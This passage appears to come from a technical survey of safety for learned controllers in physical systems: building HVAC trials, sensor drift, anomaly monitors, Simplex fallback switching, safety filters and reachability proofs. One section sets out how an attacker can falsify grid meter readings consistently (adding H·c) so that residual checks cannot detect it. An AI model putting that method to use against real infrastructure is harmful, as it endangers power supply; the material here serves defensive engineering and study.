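The study changed only 37 of the policy's 187 inputs. The reported state of charge, line loads and renewable output were always correct, and the true line loads may have helped the policy make up for wrong demand values. Because the state of charge was correct, the results don't cover the battery in the previous example. If that battery's reading were 15 points too high, a rule that aimed for 50% would hold the true charge at 35%, which would still leave 20 kWh above the minimum.

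### Evidence from real buildings

All three grid studies used simulations. Yuan and colleagues used real campus data, Hu and colleagues generated artificial demand data, and Kwon and colleagues applied artificial disturbances to a standard test network. None of the three reports a real grid incident caused by a learned controller, as expected of simulation studies. Predictions that AI will cause blackouts are not evidence that such an incident has happened.

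Learned controllers have run heating in occupied homes. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, had each of the two methods adjust a heat pump's thermostat for a month in a house in a cold climate. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained a policy on a simulated copy of a house and then let it control the real heat pump and floor-heating valves without further training. The policy kept the rooms within their comfort limits. Manjavacas and colleagues call real applications "extremely limited" and say that commercial controllers of this kind hardly exist. Results from normal operation also give little evidence of how the policy would react to a false temperature reading.

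Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) note in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* that room temperature and carbon dioxide change slowly enough to leave several minutes between commands. A message that arrives ten seconds late is therefore harmless, and software has time to check each reading. But if a thermometer stays wrong for hours, the controller can overheat the room.

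The most detailed account of how such a system handles bad readings comes from two hotels. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) describe a network that forecasts the next temperature for each air-conditioning unit every five minutes and learns from every new reading. A bad reading could therefore spoil both the next forecast and the network itself. Five checks limit the damage:

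- If a reading is missing, the software substitutes that sensor's recent average for the same time of day.
- It clips implausible temperatures to a physical range.
- It replaces invalid numbers with zero before they reach the network.
- It skips learning when the error isn't a valid number, and caps the size of every update.
- It rejects faulty cycles and refuses to start if the saved network doesn't match the expected design.

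Ali and colleagues replayed eighteen months of recorded data from one hotel through this software. They report three brief spikes in the data, of 5.1, 3.7 and 3.3 °C. The next forecasts were wrong by 0.48, 6.5 and 0.45 °C, respectively, and the errors settled within 5, 25 and 45 minutes. They attribute the 6.5 °C error to an unusually noisy period.

Three spikes are little evidence, and spikes are easy to detect. If a thermometer stuck at 22 °C, every reading would pass the range check. The network would learn to forecast 22 °C, and its accuracy, measured against those readings, would improve even as the room got hotter.

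A separate learned policy calculates the position of each cooling valve. A fixed limit lets the valve move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so a single false reading has little effect, but one that persists can fully open a closed valve in 50 minutes. Since 19 September 2026, the policy has run in shadow mode on 104 units. In this mode it calculates commands but does not control the valves, so no one can yet measure how those commands would affect the rooms.

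The trial has already exposed problems with the data. In the recorded data, the small room units' fans were always on, but in live operation they were off 23% of the time. An energy meter also needs repair. The software reports its reading as missing instead of estimating it, so the team can't yet assess the policy's energy use.

### Falsified measurements

A broken meter's reading usually conflicts with those of other meters. Suppose a line delivers 50 MW to a town that uses 50 MW. If the town's demand meter fails and reads 40 MW, the two readings differ by 10 MW. An attacker who changes both readings to 40 MW leaves no discrepancy, and a controller that relies on them schedules 10 MW too little generation.

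The same trick works on a whole network. In the simplified grid model that Hu and colleagues used, line flows and power injections depend linearly on the grid's state, so the readings are

z = H·x + errors

where x is the state and the matrix H describes the network. An attacker who adds H·c to the readings, for any c, produces

z + H·c = H·(x + c) + errors

The grid would give exactly these readings in the state x + c, so a check that uses only the readings and this model can't distinguish the attack from a real change in state. The attacker has to know H and alter the reading of every meter that c affects, so one protected meter among them can expose the attack. An accidental fault almost never produces such a consistent set of errors.

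An attacker who can alter a battery's reported charge can also time the change for just before the evening of highest demand, whereas drift in the battery's meter builds up regardless of the weather.

For these reasons, tests with random errors show little about how a controller would perform under attack. On the simulated one-legged figure described earlier, the strongest attack did far more harm than random errors within the same limit. In the voltage study, an attacker limited to the same 1% could push all 13 readings in the same direction for hours, and the averaging that suppresses random noise would not remove this error. Tests against a worst-case attack also cover accidental errors on the same sensors, as long as these stay within the attack's limit.

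Blocked messages are an exception because a jammed link and a cut cable leave the controller with the same missing data, so a test with long outages would apply to both. Kwon and colleagues say their design is also suited to cyber intrusions because it treats any difference between the sent and received measurements as a disturbance, but they tested only brief random losses. Their limit also relies on the average size and spread of the disturbance, which the designer calculates in advance and an attacker can change.

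## Detecting bad data and handing over control

A monitor is a separate component that checks whether the data and the controller can be trusted. It can compare a reading with a physical model, with other sensors, or with the data used to train the controller. Ordinary faults usually create a contradiction that the monitor can look for while the plant runs, but an attacker who falsifies all the related meters in a consistent way creates none.

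### Comparing a reading with a model

In the tank example, the thermometer drifts 0.1 °C lower every hour. The tank loses 10 W for every degree above room temperature, so a model can calculate the water's temperature from the heater power and the room temperature. After 25 hours, the model predicts 62.5 °C, while the thermometer still reads 60 °C. The monitor subtracts the prediction from the reading to get the residual, −2.5 °C, and raises an alarm if the residual's magnitude exceeds a set threshold.

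The threshold has to allow for errors in the model. If the tank actually loses 10.5 W per degree, holding it at 60 °C takes 420 W. At that power, the model predicts 62 °C, so the residual is −2 degrees even with a perfect thermometer. An engineer can calibrate this error away at installation, but a draught can bring it back. With a threshold of 3 degrees, the monitor detects the drift after 30 hours, when the water is 3 degrees too hot.

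The model must also run without readings from the suspect thermometer. A Kalman filter corrects its estimate with every reading, so the estimate follows the drift. If the filter removes a tenth of the difference between the reading and the estimate each minute, this residual is still less than 0.1 °C after 50 hours, when the thermometer reads 5 °C low.

### Comparing sensors with each other

If two thermometers differ by 3 °C, at least one is wrong, but the monitor can't tell which from the readings alone. With three thermometers, it can use a majority vote. If they read 60.1, 59.8 and 57.0 °C, the monitor rejects the third reading because the first two are close. The controller can also use the median, here 59.8 °C, so that a single faulty sensor has little influence even before it is identified.

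This comparison needs no model of the tank, so its threshold can be lower. If each thermometer has noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, the difference between two has a standard deviation of about 0.42 degrees. A threshold of four times that, 1.7 degrees, would detect the drift after about 17 hours instead of 30.

Voting among sensors fails if most of them share a fault. Three thermometers from one batch may drift together, and if only two drift, the vote rejects the good thermometer. Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to share a fault, but the monitor then needs a way to compare their readings.

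Zhang (2025), in *Resilient Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, detects corrupted sensor data in a vehicle with a lidar and two inertial navigation units, which calculate position from the vehicle's motion. For each unit, the software predicts the lidar scan expected at the position it calculated and compares that with the actual scan. When an attack corrupted one unit, its predicted scan no longer matched, and the software stopped using that unit. In a second scenario, the attack also added a false obstacle to the lidar data. The software removed the obstacle and kept using the uncorrupted unit. For three-dimensional lidar, the vehicle requests scans from others nearby to get a second view of the same scene.

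### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

A camera image has no simple physical formula to check it against. A monitor can instead measure how much the image differs from the training images. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, use conformal scoring, which turns any measure of strangeness into a rate of false alarms that the designer can choose:

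1. Before use, the designer splits the familiar data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. A scoring function, built from the training set, gives each calibration image a strangeness score.
3. In use, the same function scores each new image.
4. The monitor calculates the p-value, the fraction of calibration images with a score at least as high.
5. A p-value below a chosen limit, such as 1%, marks the image as unfamiliar.

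If 8 of 1,000 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 0.008, and the monitor flags the image. The score can be the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, because the network rebuilds familiar images well. Another network can be trained to map familiar images close to a single point, in which case the score is the new image's distance from that point.

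The monitor is guaranteed to raise the alarm on at most about 1% of familiar images, even if its scoring function assigns scores at random. The guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar images the monitor misses.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration images and the new ones were equally likely to have come in any order. Successive images from a moving car break this assumption because each closely resembles the one before. A car that spends ten minutes in an unusual but harmless tunnel may get a long run of low p-values.

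Even when the assumption holds, 1% is a lot of alarms. At 20 images a second, it means a false alarm every five seconds on average. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combine N p-values into a single score

M = ∫ (s·p₁^(s−1)) × … × (s·p_N^(s−1)) ds, for s from 0 to 1

which becomes large only when many of the p-values are small. Ten p-values of 0.5 give a score of about 0.2, and ten of 0.1 give about 38. To get ten exchangeable values at one moment, the autoencoder generates ten slightly different versions of the same image. The distance method cannot generate versions, so it uses the last few images instead. This relies on images arriving much faster than the scene changes.

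Cai and Koutsoukos tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator, with a car approaching an obstacle about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h. A network estimated the distance from camera images, and a learned controller braked. Training covered only light rain, and the test added heavier rain that affected the images but not the road. They report very few false alarms and a detection delay of less than a second.

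Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a test on airport photographs in which detection was harder. The monitor had learned from images of aircraft and ground vehicles and had to flag images of people as unfamiliar. The area under the detection curve was about 0.85, meaning that an unfamiliar image scored higher than a familiar one in about 85% of random pairs.

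### An alarm that adds up evidence

A single high score may be chance, whereas a long run of slightly raised scores probably isn't. Koutsoukos feeds M into an alarm that adds up the evidence, a standard method called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + M(t−1) − δ)

S starts at zero. Each step adds the latest score and subtracts a fixed allowance δ, so S falls back towards zero while scores are ordinary. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold, and S then returns to zero. With δ = 1 and a threshold of 10, a constant score of 3 adds 2 per step, so the alarm sounds after six steps. A constant score of 1.2 adds 0.2 per step, so the alarm takes 51 steps.

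The designer can make the alarm faster by lowering either number, but false alarms then become more common. To estimate how much, suppose that healthy scores average 0.5, with independent, bell-curve variation and a standard deviation of 1:

| Threshold | δ | Steps to alarm at a score of 3 | At a score of 1.2 | Average steps between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 51 | 140,000 |
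| 5 | 1 | 3 | 26 | 940 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 5 | 26 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 7 | Never | 2.5 billion |

Halving the threshold detects a severe fault three steps sooner but makes false alarms about 150 times as frequent. The acceptable false alarm rate depends on the plant. An average of 140,000 steps between false alarms is about three months for a tank with one reading a minute, but two hours for a car with 20 images a second.

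Slow drift can stay within the allowance δ for a long time. Suppose the tank's monitor uses the size of the residual in degrees as its score, once an hour, with δ = 1 and a threshold of 10. If the thermometer drifts by 0.1 degrees an hour, S stays at zero for the first ten hours and the alarm sounds at hour 25. If it drifts by 0.1 degrees a week, S stays at zero for ten weeks and the alarm sounds after about eleven. The water is then only 1.1 degrees too hot, so the delay may do little harm, but a constant bias of 0.9 degrees would never raise the alarm.

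Recalibration can make sensor drift harder to detect. If software reset the model every week to match the latest readings, the weekly drift would never produce a residual above 0.1 degrees.

### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) object to using unfamiliarity as an alarm, because a controller may cope with conditions it never trained on. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these changes, the pole stayed up even though the cart's movements became very unlike those in training, so an unfamiliarity detector would have interrupted a working controller.

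They propose monitoring the safety requirement itself. A network predicts the plant's next states, and the monitor calculates how close they come to a violation. For the cart, with limits of 12 degrees for the pole and 2.4 units for the position, the margin is

smallest value over the next 20 steps of: min(12 − |angle|, 2.4 − |position|)

A negative margin predicts a violation. Because the prediction can be wrong, the monitor puts a range around it and adjusts the width as it goes. It uses adaptive conformal prediction, which doesn't need exchangeability. With q for the target error rate, the working error rate a follows

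a(t+1) = a(t) + γ × (q − e(t))

where e is 1 if the last range missed the true value and 0 if it didn't. A miss lowers a, which widens the next range. Over T predictions, the actual error rate differs from q by at most (max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + γ)/(γT), whatever happens to the data.

That guarantee is weak over short runs. With a target error rate of 10%, a starting value of 10% and γ = 0.01, the error rate after T predictions is only certain to be within 91/T of the target. After 1,000 predictions, it could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. The guarantee also doesn't limit when the misses occur, so they could all fall in the few seconds before a collision.

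Wider ranges also cause more false alarms, so Lin and colleagues keep training the predictor on new data to narrow them again. They tested this combination on a small F1Tenth racing car among fixed obstacles and on a race car among moving ones. They report that the monitor raised timely alarms and caught most violations (high recall), with less loss of precision than from adaptive ranges alone. The study is good evidence about how the monitor performs in unfamiliar conditions, but it does not cover faulty sensors because it assumes that the monitor has error-free information about the plant's state and the obstacles.

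A system that detects bad data can also correct it instead of interrupting operation. In the same research programme, Lee and Lin report that correcting shifted data before the network processed it recovered up to 14.21% of average accuracy.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

The usual design for handing over control, called the Simplex architecture, pairs the learned controller with a fallback controller that is simpler and easier to analyse. A monitor lets the learned controller run while the fallback could still return the plant to safe operation, and switches to the fallback before the plant reaches a state where it no longer could.

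Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built this for a real pendulum that a motor balances upright. The state x consists of two angles and their rates of change. They calculated a region around the upright position from which the fallback, a linear controller, can recover. The matrix P describes its shape, and the monitor calculates the index

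xᵀPx

every 2 milliseconds. Near the upright position the index is close to 0, and at the edge of the region it is 1. The monitor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only once it has fallen below 0.1.

When someone pushed the pendulum hard in the experiment, the network's commands drove it towards instability. The monitor switched control to the fallback, which steadied the pole, and the network then took over again. The team also ran simulations that varied the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state on the region's edge from which the fallback failed to recover.

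The two controllers share one computer, which is divided into isolated parts by software called a hypervisor. The network runs under Linux in one part. The other part handles the sensors, monitor, fallback and motor, so they keep working if Linux crashes. The monitor also switches to the fallback if the network's command is late. In 10,000 measurements, the round trip through the network took between 0.3 and 3.98 milliseconds, and the limit was 4 milliseconds.

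In a second experiment, a small rover drove itself along a corridor about 20 metres long. The monitor used the distance to obstacles, which a lidar measured ten times a second. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed first to 1.5 and then to 1 metre a second, then stopped it until a person confirmed that it could go on. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor stopped it within one lidar period of 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover weaved but still reached the end because the monitor limited its speed near the walls.

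Nesti and colleagues recorded no false alarms and no missed hazards, but they tested only a handful of staged situations. These tests show that the mechanism works but are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Taking over from a driving model

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does report such rates from a simulation. The system predicts the movement of the car and everything around it for the next three seconds and checks for collisions and missed stop signals. It takes over from the driving model when four of the last five checks find a hazard. A conventional rule then follows the vehicle ahead at a safe distance and plans a path around obstacles. The driving model regains control after 20 consecutive checks without a hazard.

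The team added ARGUS to three end-to-end driving models and ran them on 240 routes in CARLA. Recall was 0.942, so the monitor missed about 6 of every 100 violations. Precision was 0.639, so about 36 of every 100 takeovers were unnecessary. ARGUS prevented 64.38% of violations, well below its recall, which suggests that the fallback often failed even when the takeover came in time to count as correct. On the 220 shorter routes, one of the models, UniAD, finished 14% without a violation on its own and 40% with ARGUS. That share rose to 52% when the simulator gave the monitor perfect information about its surroundings, so perception errors reduced the benefit considerably.

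Wang and colleagues also varied how much evidence a takeover requires, using UniAD on ten routes:

| Checks that must find a hazard | Precision | Recall | Routes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest one | 0.300 | 1.000 | 30% |
| 3 of the last 5 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 40% |
| 4 of the last 5 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 60% |
| 5 of the last 5 | 0.571 | 0.667 | 20% |
| 8 of the last 10 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 20% |

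This is the same trade-off as in the accumulating alarm: requiring too little evidence causes needless takeovers, while requiring too much makes the monitor miss hazards. With ten routes, each route changes the last column by 10 percentage points, so the exact optimum means little.

### Filtering commands instead of switching

A safety filter leaves the learned controller in charge and changes a command only when it would take the plant out of a safe set. The filter describes the safe set with a function h of the plant's state that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. If the water must never exceed 70 °C, then h = 70 − temperature. Among all possible commands, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's that satisfies

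rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

A function h for which such a command always exists is called a control barrier function. The closer the plant is to the edge, the more slowly the inequality lets it approach. With α = 0.5 per hour, the tank may warm by up to 5 degrees an hour at 60 °C, 2.5 at 65 °C and 0 at 70 °C. At 60 °C the 800 W heater can warm the tank by only 3.4 degrees an hour, so the filter doesn't limit it. The filter limits the power to 740 W at 65 °C and to 500 W at 70 °C, where the heater only replaces the heat lost to the room.

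This works only if the temperature is right. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) points out that most variants of the method assume that the controller has the plant's true state. When it has only an estimate, the inequality needs a margin:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h + margin

with both sides calculated from the estimate. The margin has to cover the largest difference that an error of the permitted size could make. For the tank, each degree of possible error lowers the permitted power by 48 W, so allowing for 5 degrees costs 240 W. If the learned controller demanded full power all the time, the water would settle at these temperatures:

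| | No margin | Margin for 5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer correct | 70 °C | 65.9 °C |
| Thermometer 5 degrees low | 74.1 °C | 70 °C |

The margin keeps the water within its limit when the thermometer is wrong, but reduces the usable range by 4 degrees when the thermometer is right.

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) demonstrated such a filter on a real Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. Choosing the margin remains difficult. According to *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026), one type of filter uses two fixed constants, which can allow violations when the error varies. A version that tunes the constants guarantees only that the system stays within an enlarged safe set once the error passes a certain size. Other filters require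 a command that is safe for every state the plant might be in, and they are more cautious and harder to apply to large systems.

Every safety margin assumes a limit on the sensor error, but a drifting thermometer eventually exceeds any limit. A detector can limit how large an error goes unnoticed. If the residual check reliably catches errors above 3 degrees, the filter needs a margin for only 3 degrees, and a healthy tank can reach 67.5 °C. The filter keeps the tank safe while the error is still too small to detect. It doesn't correct ordinary poor control, such as water that sits at 65 °C instead of 60 °C, because that temperature is well inside the safe set.

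### When the fallback uses the same sensor

Switching to a fallback controller doesn't help if it uses the same bad data. If the thermometer reads 5 °C low, a PID fallback heats the water to 65 °C, just as the learned controller did. On the rover, the monitor and the fallback both used the lidar. The pendulum's network, monitor and fallback all depended on the same two angle sensors. ARGUS gets its information about the road from camera images, so fog could affect both it and the driving model. Sensor faults and control delays are outside its stated scope.

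Nesti and colleagues reply that their fallback uses the lidar instead of the camera because a lidar measures distance directly and is less affected by light conditions. They also say that the lidar would usually miss an obstacle only if it malfunctioned or was spoofed, and they recommend a separate fault detector for the sensors. That advice is sound, but this section is about such malfunctions, and their experiments did not include one.

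Zhang uses barrier functions that account for sensor faults and attacks. A mobile robot using this method avoided a pedestrian, while the comparison method led to a collision.

Some plants allow a fallback that doesn't use the suspect sensor. For example, the tank's heater could stay at 400 W. The water would then settle 40 degrees above room temperature, between 55 and 65 °C for a room between 15 and 25 °C. This controls the temperature poorly, but the error has a known limit.

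### When the switch comes too late

The longer a system takes to detect bad data, the less time it has to recover. In the rain test, a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h covers 28 of the 100 metres to the obstacle during a one-second detection delay. Braking as hard as in the earlier fog example takes another 64 metres, so half a second more delay would cause a collision. Late alerts are also central to the Tesla inquiry, where the fallback is a human driver who needs time to react.

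Computing time also matters. ARGUS needed 365 milliseconds per check to process its camera images. If a real car ran its checks one after another, four would take about 1.5 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres a second would travel about 44 metres. The designers point out that the monitor runs alongside the driving model and is the faster of the two. When the simulator supplied the surroundings directly, a check took about 4 milliseconds, so faster perception would remove most of the delay.

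The usual solution is to switch controllers based on a prediction. ARGUS, for example, predicts three seconds ahead. For the pendulum, a wrong command could in principle make recovery impossible before the next check, so the monitor should test the predicted next state. Nesti and colleagues left this step out to save computing time. They argue that the region they treat as recoverable is much smaller than the true one, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. A monitor can also calculate every state the plant could enter before the next check, but they warn that this may take more computing power than a fast control loop has. Switching earlier always leaves more time for recovery, but it also causes more unnecessary takeovers.

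### Switching back and forth

Two controllers that are each stable can make the plant unstable when they alternate. Suppose two deviations, x and y, change as follows at each step:

| | Next x | Next y |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 2y | 0 |
| Controller B | 0 | 2x |

Either controller, A or B, brings both deviations, x and y, to zero within two steps when used alone. But if the system starts at x = 0 and y = 1 and control alternates between A and B, A gives x = 2, B then gives y = 4, and A then gives x = 8. The deviation doubles at every step, although neither controller is faulty.

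Designers try to prevent this by making it harder for the network to regain control than to lose it. The pendulum's index has to fall from 1 to below 0.1 before the network gets control back, and the rover waits for a person after a full stop. ARGUS requires 20 clear checks. In the ten-route test, 60% of routes had no violation with that setting, compared with 40% when the network returned after 10 clear checks and 50% when it returned after 40. These rules slow the cycle but don't remove its cause, because a network whose sensor is still faulty will drive the plant back to the boundary each time it regains control. It would also be sensible to keep the fallback in control after a few takeovers in a short time, until someone has inspected the plant.

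The handover can also disturb the plant. If the tank's reading is at the set-point and the PID fallback starts with its integral term at zero, the heater drops from 400 W to zero at the switch. Setting the integral term to match the current power avoids this.

A safety filter can switch its correction on and off rapidly at the edge of the safe set, even without a second controller to alternate with. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) attributes this chattering to jumps in the state estimate when new measurements arrive. Allowing for larger jumps than actually occur reduced the chattering but made the filter slightly more conservative.

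### When stopping is dangerous

Many fallbacks stop the machine. That suits a rover in a corridor, where a needless stop only causes a delay. But a balanced pendulum falls over if the motor stops, so its fallback has to keep controlling it. A chemical reactor whose reaction produces heat still needs cooling after the feed shuts off, and a car that stops in a motorway lane obstructs the traffic behind it.

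ARGUS treats an unexplained standstill as a hazard. If the car stays nearly stationary without a stop signal, the monitor takes over and looks for a way round the obstruction. On the 220 shorter routes, this cut stalls per kilometre by 75% on average. The fallback therefore has to drive well, which makes it more complex and harder to analyse than a brake. It also needs working sensors, so a car whose cameras have failed may have only bad options left. The alternative is to slow down early, while the data are still good enough for the car to reach a safe stopping place.

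## Proving a safety requirement despite error and delay

Monitors and fallbacks act once something has started to go wrong, but engineers can also calculate, before a plant runs, whether any measurement error or delay within stated limits could make it break a safety requirement. If the system is small enough, they can prove that the requirement holds in every case within those limits, including cases that tests would miss.

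### Turning a requirement into a formal statement

"The tank should stay close to 60 °C" is too vague to prove. A formal safety requirement has to state how close, for how long, from which starting states, and with how much error and delay. Let x be the water's deviation from 60 °C and e the thermometer's error, both in degrees. Suppose the tank keeps its heat, as in the earlier integrator, and each minute the controller removes half of the deviation it reads. The requirement could then be:

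If |x| ≤ 0.2 at the start and in the minute before it, |e| ≤ 0.2 in every minute, and the readings are either all current or all one minute old, then |x| ≤ 0.5 in every minute of the next hour.

The limit on e permits any sequence of errors up to 0.2 degrees, including a constant bias and errors an attacker chooses. It excludes the thermometer that reads 3 degrees low. A requirement can also set a deadline, for example that cold water must get within 0.5 degrees of its target in 20 minutes.

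### A safe network in an unsafe loop

Many verification tools prove properties of a neural network on its own. Suppose a network orders a change of −0.8 times the reading. For readings between −1 and 1, a tool can prove that the network always pushes the temperature towards the target and never orders a change of more than 0.8 degrees. Both properties still hold if the readings arrive two minutes late, but the loop is then unstable because its gain of 0.8 exceeds the limit of about 0.62 for that delay.

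Tran and Xiang point out that a requirement for a network usually concerns its outputs, whereas a requirement for a loop concerns the state of the plant. Checking even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so with every known method the running time can grow very rapidly with the network's size. Even so, their survey mentions one tool for checking networks alone that handles up to 50,000 neurons and another that works on image classifiers with tens to hundreds of millions of parameters. The networks in the closed-loop studies below have at most about a thousand neurons, because a loop proof has to follow the network and the plant through many steps, and any imprecision in one step carries over to the next.

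### How one late reading can defeat a simple proof

With current readings, the tank's loop is

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5·(x(t) + e(t)) = 0.5·x(t) − 0.5·e(t)

If x and e are both at most 0.2 in size, the next deviation is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. The same argument applies to every later minute, so the deviation never exceeds 0.2 degrees. No smaller bound is possible, because a constant error of −0.2 eventually brings the water to 0.2 degrees above its target.

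If the reading is one minute late, the loop becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5·(x(t−1) + e(t))

If the water starts exactly on target, a single error of −0.2 degrees adds 0.1 degrees in the next minute. With no further errors, the deviations are 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0, −0.025, −0.025, −0.0125, 0 and so on, where each group of four is −1/4 times the group before. In the worst case, every error has the sign that makes all these effects add up, giving a total of 0.25 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …), or one third of a degree.

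A simple program might instead keep one range for each minute's deviation and add the widths. If r(t) is the largest deviation it considers possible at minute t, it calculates

r(t+1) = r(t) + 0.5·r(t−1) + 0.1

| Minute | True largest deviation | Bound from adding widths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 4.68 |

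The second bound passes the permitted 0.5 degrees in minute 4 and then grows by about 37% a minute without limit. It becomes too loose in minute 3, where the program combines a deviation of 0.2 in minute 2 with one of −0.1 in minute 1. Those two can't occur together, because the deviation reaches 0.2 in minute 2 only if it was +0.1 in minute 1.

The remedy is to keep track of which pairs of present and past deviations are possible. Let a, b and c be numbers between −1 and 1 that stand for the errors in the first three minutes:

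x(1) = 0.1a

x(2) = 0.1a + 0.1b

x(3) = x(2) − 0.5·x(1) + 0.1c = 0.05a + 0.1b + 0.1c

Because a appears in two terms that partly cancel, the largest possible x(3) is 0.25, which is correct. On a graph of x(1) against x(2), the possible pairs form a slanted parallelogram with half the area of the rectangle that the simple program uses. For the permitted starting deviations of up to 0.2 degrees, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.4 degrees in the first two minutes and less after that, so the requirement holds with and without the delay.

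Even without delay, a program can fail if it evaluates x − 0.5·(x + e) term by term. It then treats the two x's as independent, and its bound grows by half every minute. Here an engineer can combine the terms by hand. In a loop with a neural network, x passes through hundreds of neurons before it comes back, so the verification tool has to keep track of how the two x's are related.

### Forward reachable sets

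Forward reachability takes all permitted starting states and calculates a set that contains every state the plant could enter one step later, then two steps later, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the requirement holds. The user supplies the trained network, equations for the plant, the set of starting states, limits on the disturbances and the number of steps.

Sums with shared symbols, like those for x(1) to x(3), describe shapes called zonotopes. Each step adds symbols, so tools regularly merge the small ones into a box, which keeps the calculation manageable but loses some of the connections between values. For curved functions, a Taylor model replaces the function with a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's largest error. Polynomial zonotopes combine the two ideas by allowing products of the shared symbols.

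The calculated sets are nearly always larger than the true ones. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) explains that this makes the result one-sided. PROVEN means that the requirement holds for the model, but UNKNOWN can mean that the plant is unsafe or just that the sets were too loose.

The choice of polynomial can make an enclosure loose. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate at one point, and for some functions it is useless beyond a certain distance from that point, however many terms it has. Xie and Alanwar give the example of 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. With a polynomial of degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole interval, gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

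Suppose the tank's network switches smoothly between a gentle rule and a strong one by blending them with the weight 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)), where a smaller τ means a sharper switch. A Taylor polynomial centred on the switching point can cover at most π × τ to either side. With τ = 0.1 degrees, that is 0.31 degrees, so a tool would have to split any wider set into pieces. Xie and Alanwar report that changing the polynomial turned some results from UNKNOWN into PROVEN. Their proofs cover only the sampling instants in a step-by-step model of the plant, so covering the continuous motion between samples requires additional error bounds.

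In the annual ARCH competition, research groups run verification tools on shared problems, and one category covers neural-network controllers. According to Xie and Alanwar, every tool that entered the nonlinear category in the last five years used Taylor expansions. If so, when those tools all return UNKNOWN for a problem, the result is weak evidence that the plant is unsafe, because they may all have failed for the same reason.

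### Working backwards from the unsafe states

A backward method starts with the unsafe states and calculates which earlier states could lead to them. The requirement holds if none of those earlier states is a permitted starting state. Running a network backwards is difficult because many inputs can produce the same command, so the tool has to search the plant's operating range for every such input.

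Whether an approximate set of states should be too large or too small depends on the requirement being proved. If the plant must avoid danger, the set has to contain every state that might lead to danger, so it can safely include extra states. If the plant must reach a goal, every state in the set has to lead to the goal whatever the disturbances, so the approximation may only leave states out.

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, combine forward and backward calculations. For a 50-step problem, they calculate 47 steps forwards from the start and 3 backwards from the unsafe states, then check that the two sets don't overlap. They also repeat each backward calculation, searching only within the previous result. On their largest problem, this gave a set more than 2,900 times smaller than an earlier tool's. Their sets can cover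 several steps jointly instead of one box at a time, like the pairs of deviations in the tank.

They tested the method on three problems from the ARCH collection, on a desktop processor. The table gives the range of running times for a small, a medium and a large network:

| | Cart | Car | Aircraft attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Hidden layers × neurons in each | 3 × 50 to 200 | 1 × 250 to 1,000 | 3 × 32 to 128 |
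| Simulated time | 2 s | 10 s | 1 s |
| Forward only, both properties | 2–3 s | 19–49 min | 97–120 min |
| Combined, avoiding danger | 6–9 s | 4–7 min | 58–70 min |
| Combined, reaching the goal | 10–17 s | 4–6 min | 122–178 min |

A single forward run can settle both properties, so its time should be compared with the sum of the last two rows. By that measure, the combined method was two to four times faster on the car, about half as fast on the aircraft, and several times slower on the cart. Analysing one second of flight with a network of fewer than 400 neurons took hours.

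In all three problems the network receives the exact, current state. The method allows for disturbances to the plant's motion, but these are tiny on the car (0.0001 in the equation for speed) and zero on the aircraft. Adding a one-step delay would require tracking the previous state too, doubling the number of variables. These run times are therefore a rough lower estimate of how long a proof with late, inaccurate readings would take.

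### Hamilton-Jacobi analysis with an uncertain state

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis also works backwards, but it covers the state space with a grid of points. Each state has a margin, the distance to the nearest unsafe state, which is 0.5 − |x| for the tank. For each grid point, the method calculates

V(x, t) = the smallest margin from time t to the end, under the worst disturbances

The computation starts at the end of the period, where V equals the current margin, and works backward in small time steps, choosing the disturbance that reduces the margin fastest at each point. A state is safe if V is positive. The plant may be nonlinear and the unsafe region may have any shape.

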